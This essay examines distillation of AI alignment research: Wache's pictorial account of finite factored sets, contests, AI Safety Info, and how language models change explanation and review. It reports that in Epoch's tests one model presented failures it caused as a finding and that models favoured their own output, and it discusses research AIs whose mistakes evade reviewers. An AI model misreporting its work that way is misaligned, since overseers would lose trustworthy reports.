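A partition divides a set into parts so that every object is in exactly one part. For example, a set containing a blue square, a blue circle, an orange square and an orange circle can be partitioned by colour or by shape. In Wache's explanation, a partition is a property that the objects can have.

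A factorisation is a collection of partitions that together pick out every object exactly once. Choose one part from each partition, and exactly one object must belong to all the parts chosen. Colour and shape pass this test, as a grid shows:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 1% | 9% |
| **Orange** | 81% | 9% |

If we ignore the percentages for now, each cell stands for one object. If we replace the orange circle with a second orange square, one cell is empty and another holds two objects, so colour and shape no longer factorise the set. The formal definition uses a product of sets and a one-to-one correspondence to state the same condition, but a reader can see an empty cell without knowing those terms. The grid also shows why a set of three objects has no factorisation into two partitions, because three objects can't fill a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns.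 Another rule excludes the partition that puts everything in a single part, much as we leave out 1 when factorising 6.

Wache also sets exercises. Their examples include a set with some combinations missing and a single partition that is a factorisation by itself, because it puts each object in its own part. This is close to Rice's advice to show surprising cases along with the obvious ones.

Wache's percentages are the chances of drawing each object. We can define a third property, "matching", which holds for the blue square and the orange circle but not for the other two. The chance of a match is 1 in 10 among blue objects and 9 in 90 among orange ones. These are equal, so colour and matching are independent. Colour and shape are dependent, because 10 per cent of blue draws are squares and 90 per cent of orange ones are. In Garrabrant's framework, independent properties must share no factors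 and dependent ones must share at least one. Colour and matching therefore serve as the factors. Colour depends only on itself, while shape depends on both factors, so colour counts as coming before shape.

Many readers found this last step hard to accept. One wrote a short program that chose the second property first, used it to choose the other, and produced the same percentages. Wache replied that this works only with exactly the right numbers, since any small change would make colour and matching dependent. That satisfied the reader, but another still wanted a reason to rule out such a coincidence in this example. Wache agreed that a textbook theorem would have supplied one, but that the example didn't meet its conditions. Another commenter found a flaw in Wache's argument for excluding other causal explanations, and Wache rewrote it. A moderator who selected the post for LessWrong's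 curated list praised the pictures and exercises. But the moderator found the pictures less helpful towards the end, and came away with weaker intuitions about causal inference.

On LessWrong's tag page *Finite Factored Sets*, Wache's distillation has 189 karma and 35 comments, while Garrabrant's original post, from May 2021, has 157 karma and 97 comments. The distillation was far more popular than the six later posts in which Garrabrant developed the mathematics in detail, which have between 21 and 36 karma each. But karma measures popularity, and people may vote for a post because they enjoyed the drawings, even if they didn't learn how to factorise a set. The original's larger number of comments might reflect confusion or deeper interest.

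Wache also had help that a contest entrant would usually lack. Wentworth taught the workshop, and Wache thanked Garrabrant and four others for feedback and discussions. If this case supports any of Rice's strategies, it supports mentorship, but a single success could be due as much to the writer's ability as to the help.

Most distillations attracted much less attention. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, the LessWrong tag page for this kind of writing, includes eight posts from May to December 2022 that rewrite alignment research and are labelled distillations in their titles. Their median karma is about 20. One, a distillation and critique of shard theory, has 150, and none of the others has more than 42. An account of Evan Hubinger's work on training stories, written for SERI MATS, has 15. Khoja's winning contest entry, which doesn't have the word in its title, has 41. There is no sign that many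 people were using these explanations, but low karma doesn't make them bad, since a specialised post may help its few readers a great deal.

A later LessWrong review of *Call For Distillers* reached a similar judgement from experience. The reviewer thought a wave of distillation projects had followed the call, though perhaps not because of it. Some were great, but many felt "kinda meh", and the reviewer had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. They thought this was because good distillation takes a lot of skill, but writing a distillation is also a natural way to learn a subject. It was reasonable for each learner to publish, but the combined output made the good distillations harder to find. The reviewer had sometimes recommended the practice themselves.

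They did not blame Wentworth, who had specified the skills and advised people to invest in them. He had asked for people skilled at distilling research, but the contests and the exercises at SERI MATS had produced only individual distillations. Prizes that small could hardly have done more. The Berkeley contest paid an average of $187.50 per entry, and 31 of the 48 entries won nothing. If a typical entry took the 24 hours Thomas spent on Wentworth's mathematics, entrants earned an average of just under $8 an hour.

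## What distillation does for newcomers, and what language models change

A distillation may bring newcomers into alignment research by helping the people who read it, and also by training its writer and showing others what the writer can do. These claims need separate evidence, because writing a piece can teach the writer a great deal even if nobody else finds it useful. The LessWrong commenter who thought most distillations were useless to other people still found writing their own worthwhile as an exercise. A chemistry student who wanted to learn AI quickly responded to Wentworth's call on the EA Forum, saying that distilling looked like a good way to do it.

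### What writing does for the writer

Writing an explanation forces choices that reading does not. Someone reading the definition of a factorisation can move on feeling that it makes sense, but someone explaining it has to come up with an example. If they pick three objects sorted by colour and shape, they will find an empty cell in the grid and realise they had misunderstood the definition. Thomas, for example, had followed Wentworth's mathematics but still had to ask why it needed more than one decision.

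The finished piece also gives a mentor something to judge. The organiser of the Berkeley contest found a few benefits of this kind. Most of the five entries from Berkeley came from students who had no previous contact with the university's effective altruism group, and one of those newcomers won $500. A couple of them later joined summer reading groups or came to social events, and one was about to attend an effective altruism conference. An earlier, smaller contest on AI safety drew seven entrants, including two talented computer science students who were new to the subject. People also began asking the organiser for names so they could invite the winners to events or find promising students to mentor.

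The organiser also asked Wentworth for feedback, and Wentworth judged the winner, Adam Khoja, to be at about the right level for SERI MATS. The organiser took this as a sign that the contest could identify research talent, at least to some degree. Khoja had explained Wentworth's own selection theorems, so Wentworth was well placed to notice a misunderstanding. But one judgement about the top entry is little evidence of how well the ranking worked. Testing that would also require assessing the entrants who won nothing, since some of them may have been just as ready for the programme.

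Callum McDougall, who won one of the contest's $500 prizes, was co-leading the Distillation for Alignment Practicum by September. This quick move from student to teacher probably reflects McDougall's existing abilities more than what he learned from a single contest entry.

Magdalena Wache's later work is a better example of distilling as a route into research, because it stayed on the same subject. In the summer of 2024, Wache took part in a three-month fellowship in London run by PIBBSS, an organisation that pairs researchers from other fields with alignment mentors. There she worked on a full formal account of factored space models, a way of describing causes at different levels of abstraction. The models grew out of the theory of Garrabrant's that she had explained in pictures. The organisers praised the rigour of the work and said her skill at distillation had made difficult concepts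 more accessible. Olah and Carter would have expected a good distiller to explain a theory and then help to extend it, as Wache did.

Without a comparison group, none of this shows that distilling caused anyone's career. People who finish a demanding piece of writing are likely to be more able and more motivated than those who don't. In the Berkeley contest, 165 people registered interest and the organiser received 48 entries. A programme with more good applicants than places could separate the effect of training from that of selection by choosing among them at random and following both groups for a few years. But a mentor who only wants to find promising people just needs to know whether those who write good distillations tend to do good research, and the contest offers one encouraging case.

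### AI Safety Info and its readers

The most sustained attempt to help readers was AI Safety Info, also called Stampy, an interactive collection of questions and answers that Rob Miles started and volunteers wrote. Its organisers thought that ordinary FAQs are either so long that people can't find their question or so short that they don't answer it. The site starts with a few example questions, and opening one brings up related ones. Readers can also search the answers using a language model, or ask the editors to answer a new question.

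*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. The organisers argued that knowing where to send a newcomer takes a lot of hard-to-find knowledge, and that a single site suited to many kinds of reader would let anybody send everyone the same link. They expected more people to enter the field well prepared, existing researchers to spend less time answering basic questions, and research to go faster. They also described writing for the site as a way into the field for aspiring researchers, who would get feedback, company and a large audience.

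The fellowship chose its writers through trial work. Applicants wrote or improved answers on the site until 6 March 2023 and commented on each other's drafts. For a second round that July, the organisers chose fellows mainly by how they performed in a three-day "write-a-thon", which also had prizes of up to $1,000. Trial work of this kind tests more of a distiller's job than a contest does, because applicants have to take criticism and improve other people's writing.

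A reader who asked whether the earlier public contests had inspired the fellowship was told that they hadn't, and that those contests had no clear outlet for what people wrote. The site provides one, which is a real advantage. A contest entry goes up as a post and soon drops out of view, whereas an answer on a maintained site stays where people look for it, and editors can correct it. However, the site covers hundreds of topics in short summaries with links. A beginner can learn there what infra-Bayesianism is for, but the summaries can't do the job that Demski advertised.

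In July 2023 the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its addresses. A full first cohort of fellows would have cost $37,500, or a little under two dollars for each of those visitors, and later visitors could still read the answers. That seems cheap, although the figure leaves out the work of the volunteers who built the site. At about the same time, another member of the project called traffic "pretty low" and expected it to rise after a proper launch. The site had a small launch that October.

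Visits are a poor measure of onboarding. The reader who asked about traffic also asked how many visitors ended up wanting to get involved, and neither reply included a number. If one visitor in a thousand had gone on to do useful work in the field, the site would have been bringing in 20 people a month, which would easily have justified the fellowships. At one in a million, it would have taken about four years to bring in one person. Oderinwale suggests that projects like this collect data on how long people spend with an explanation and whether they understand the subject better afterwards, partly because funders need such evidence. The editors would have learned more from a short quiz before and after reading than from another count of visitors.

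### Language models as explainers

In 2022 a reader of Wentworth's call asked when language models could start distilling, beginning with the long series of early essays on LessWrong. Another wondered whether anyone had trained GPT-3 on LessWrong or EA Forum posts and had it try. The second reader expected the result to be mostly entertaining, but thought that if the model was bad at it, people would at least get practice in recognising empty writing, and there could be a monthly award for guessing which post a machine had written.

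By mid-2023, volunteers at AI Safety Info had an early chatbot that searched the alignment literature and passed what it found to a GPT model, which composed an answer. Such a chatbot eases the problem that made Issa Rice think exposition was harder than teaching, because readers who get lost can ask it questions. Unlike Demski's readers, who had no such tool, they can ask what an "inframeasure" is, ask for a simpler example, and then check a guess about the next definition.

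The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, and the research group Epoch AI has tested whether they can do its staff's work. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe it in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a human. Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision.

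GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who knew the subject would probably suspect the set-up, but a newcomer reading a fluent summary of the experiment would believe something false. Fable 5.1 also had trouble communicating clearly when it designed a chart. It had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but crammed in too much information, whereas a human designer produced a simple chart.

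The difficulty remains with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models reached the standard expected of Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. On research tasks, the models still struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans. So it would be risky to have a model judge whether its own explanation is better than a person's.

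These tests are only indirect evidence about distillation. Epoch's tasks mostly involve producing research, which is harder than explaining someone else's finished paper. A human distiller would also correct a model's draft instead of publishing its first attempt. The results are a reason not to let models explain research unsupervised, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly a good distiller could work with a model.

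Language models could save a lot of work on some parts of distillation. Oderinwale attributes Distill's trouble partly to the need for a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist on each article. In Epoch's test, models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A subject specialist today could probably build an interactive article without the other two. The specialist would still need to decide what to show, because the models were weak at that kind of judgement.

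Olah and Carter's model of interpretive labour helps to show when a human still saves time. Suppose a language model can write an explanation at almost no cost, so that a reader needs b hours to understand it and another c hours to check it for mistakes. If N readers each ask for their own explanation, they spend (b + c)N hours between them. If one knowledgeable person spends v hours checking a version for everybody, the total is v + bN. The shared version takes less time when

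N > v / c

If an expert spends 10 hours and each reader would otherwise spend half an hour (both figures are invented), the expert's work saves time overall when there are more than 20 readers. This assumes that readers can check an explanation themselves. Newcomers often can't, which strengthens the case for an expert. But a private explanation can be fitted to what one reader already knows, which reduces the time that reader needs. A distiller may therefore do more good by checking and correcting explanations than by writing them from scratch, at least where a topic has more than a handful of readers.

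Capable models haven't made every researcher's ideas accessible either. *Understanding Trust project update* describes a project that an alignment researcher ran in spring 2025 with four mentees, two of whom became co-authors on the underlying paper. The researcher recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos that explained the research agenda, but admitted to being bad at that side of the work. Somebody still had to take responsibility for turning the recordings into something outsiders could use, which is the job Wentworth had in mind for an adjunct distiller.

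### Research that people have not yet understood

Language models also create more research to explain. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-produced results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. A computer had checked the Unique Games proof, so mathematicians could know the result was true before anyone could explain why.

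Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It relied on earlier work without discussing why that work could be used despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for the "completeness and soundness claims" of one component. Roughly, these are the claims that correct inputs pass a test and that any input that often passes must resemble a correct one. Astra assembled reasonable versions from statements scattered across the paper.

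The machine distilled the proof well, clearing up confusion that another machine had created. But it relied on Moshkovitz, who knew which claims a proof of this kind must contain, asked for them by name and could tell that the answer was reasonable. A student without that background would not have known what was missing.

Human authors have begun to explain ideas that they credit to AI. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network. Finding one this fast without using randomness had been an open problem for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they said AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention",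 and that their own work was to verify the argument carefully and then "simplify and clarify the treatment".

This is close to what Wentworth asked distillers to do, except that the original author was a language model. It also reverses the credit problem that Olah and Carter described, because the people who made the argument readable are the paper's authors. If machines produce more of the new ideas, researchers may earn more of their reputation by checking and explaining them. One famous problem is weak evidence for that, since its solution would have attracted attention however well it was explained.

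Conferences are already changing their rules. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and lists 1,665 for 2027. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Because such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own talk, the committee requires a video in which an author explains the paper.

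STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video on why the problem matters, the intuition behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If all 1,665 papers come with a video of that length, authors will have recorded 555 to about 830 hours of explanation. The rule tests whether authors understand their work, but STOC will not make the videos public, so students can't use them to learn the subject.

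Alignment research is heading the same way. Anthropic has used AI agents as automated alignment researchers to look for ways to train a model out of failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best method the agents found beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. People can compare such methods by benchmark scores without understanding why the best one works, so a method could come into use before anyone has explained it.

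*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect more trouble in alignment than in mathematics. Many alignment questions have no clear standard for a right answer, and people's judgement about them can be systematically wrong. Developers train research AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Safety assessments may also draw on far more research than before, with hidden connections between the results. Humans may be unable to follow some arguments about very advanced AI.

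If an explanation of a proof is misleading, mathematicians can still use a proof checker. When a conceptual argument is about whether an AI system is safe, the people making the decision may have only the explanation to rely on. Having the model that did the research write that explanation offers limited protection, because it may well repeat its own mistakes, and better prose could make them harder to notice. Human distillers would test whether a person can follow the argument at all, which is a reason to have them that Wentworth didn't mention in 2022. If they couldn't follow it, saying so would be useful to whoever has to rely on the argument.

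### When a model writes the exercise

If a student asks a language model to write a distillation, readers may get a better text than the student could have written, but the student misses most of the training. Students learn by finding an example, discovering that it fails and working out why, and these steps are also the easiest to hand over to a model. A student would keep most of the benefit by writing a draft first and then asking a model to look for mistakes, or by having the model play a confused beginner.

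A mentor can also learn less about a writer from the text now. In 2022, a clear account of selection theorems was decent evidence that Khoja understood them, because it was hard to produce one without understanding the subject. A contest with the same rules today would attract polished entries from people who had barely read the original, and the judges would have to find the subtle mistakes in them. AI Safety Info watches applicants give feedback over several weeks, which is somewhat harder to fake, but that feedback is also written.

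A contest could easily copy STOC's solution on a small scale by asking finalists to explain their pieces on a call and work through an example they hadn't seen. At 20 minutes each, calls about the 19 entries in Berkeley's final ranking would have taken a little over six hours, a small addition to the work of running the contest.
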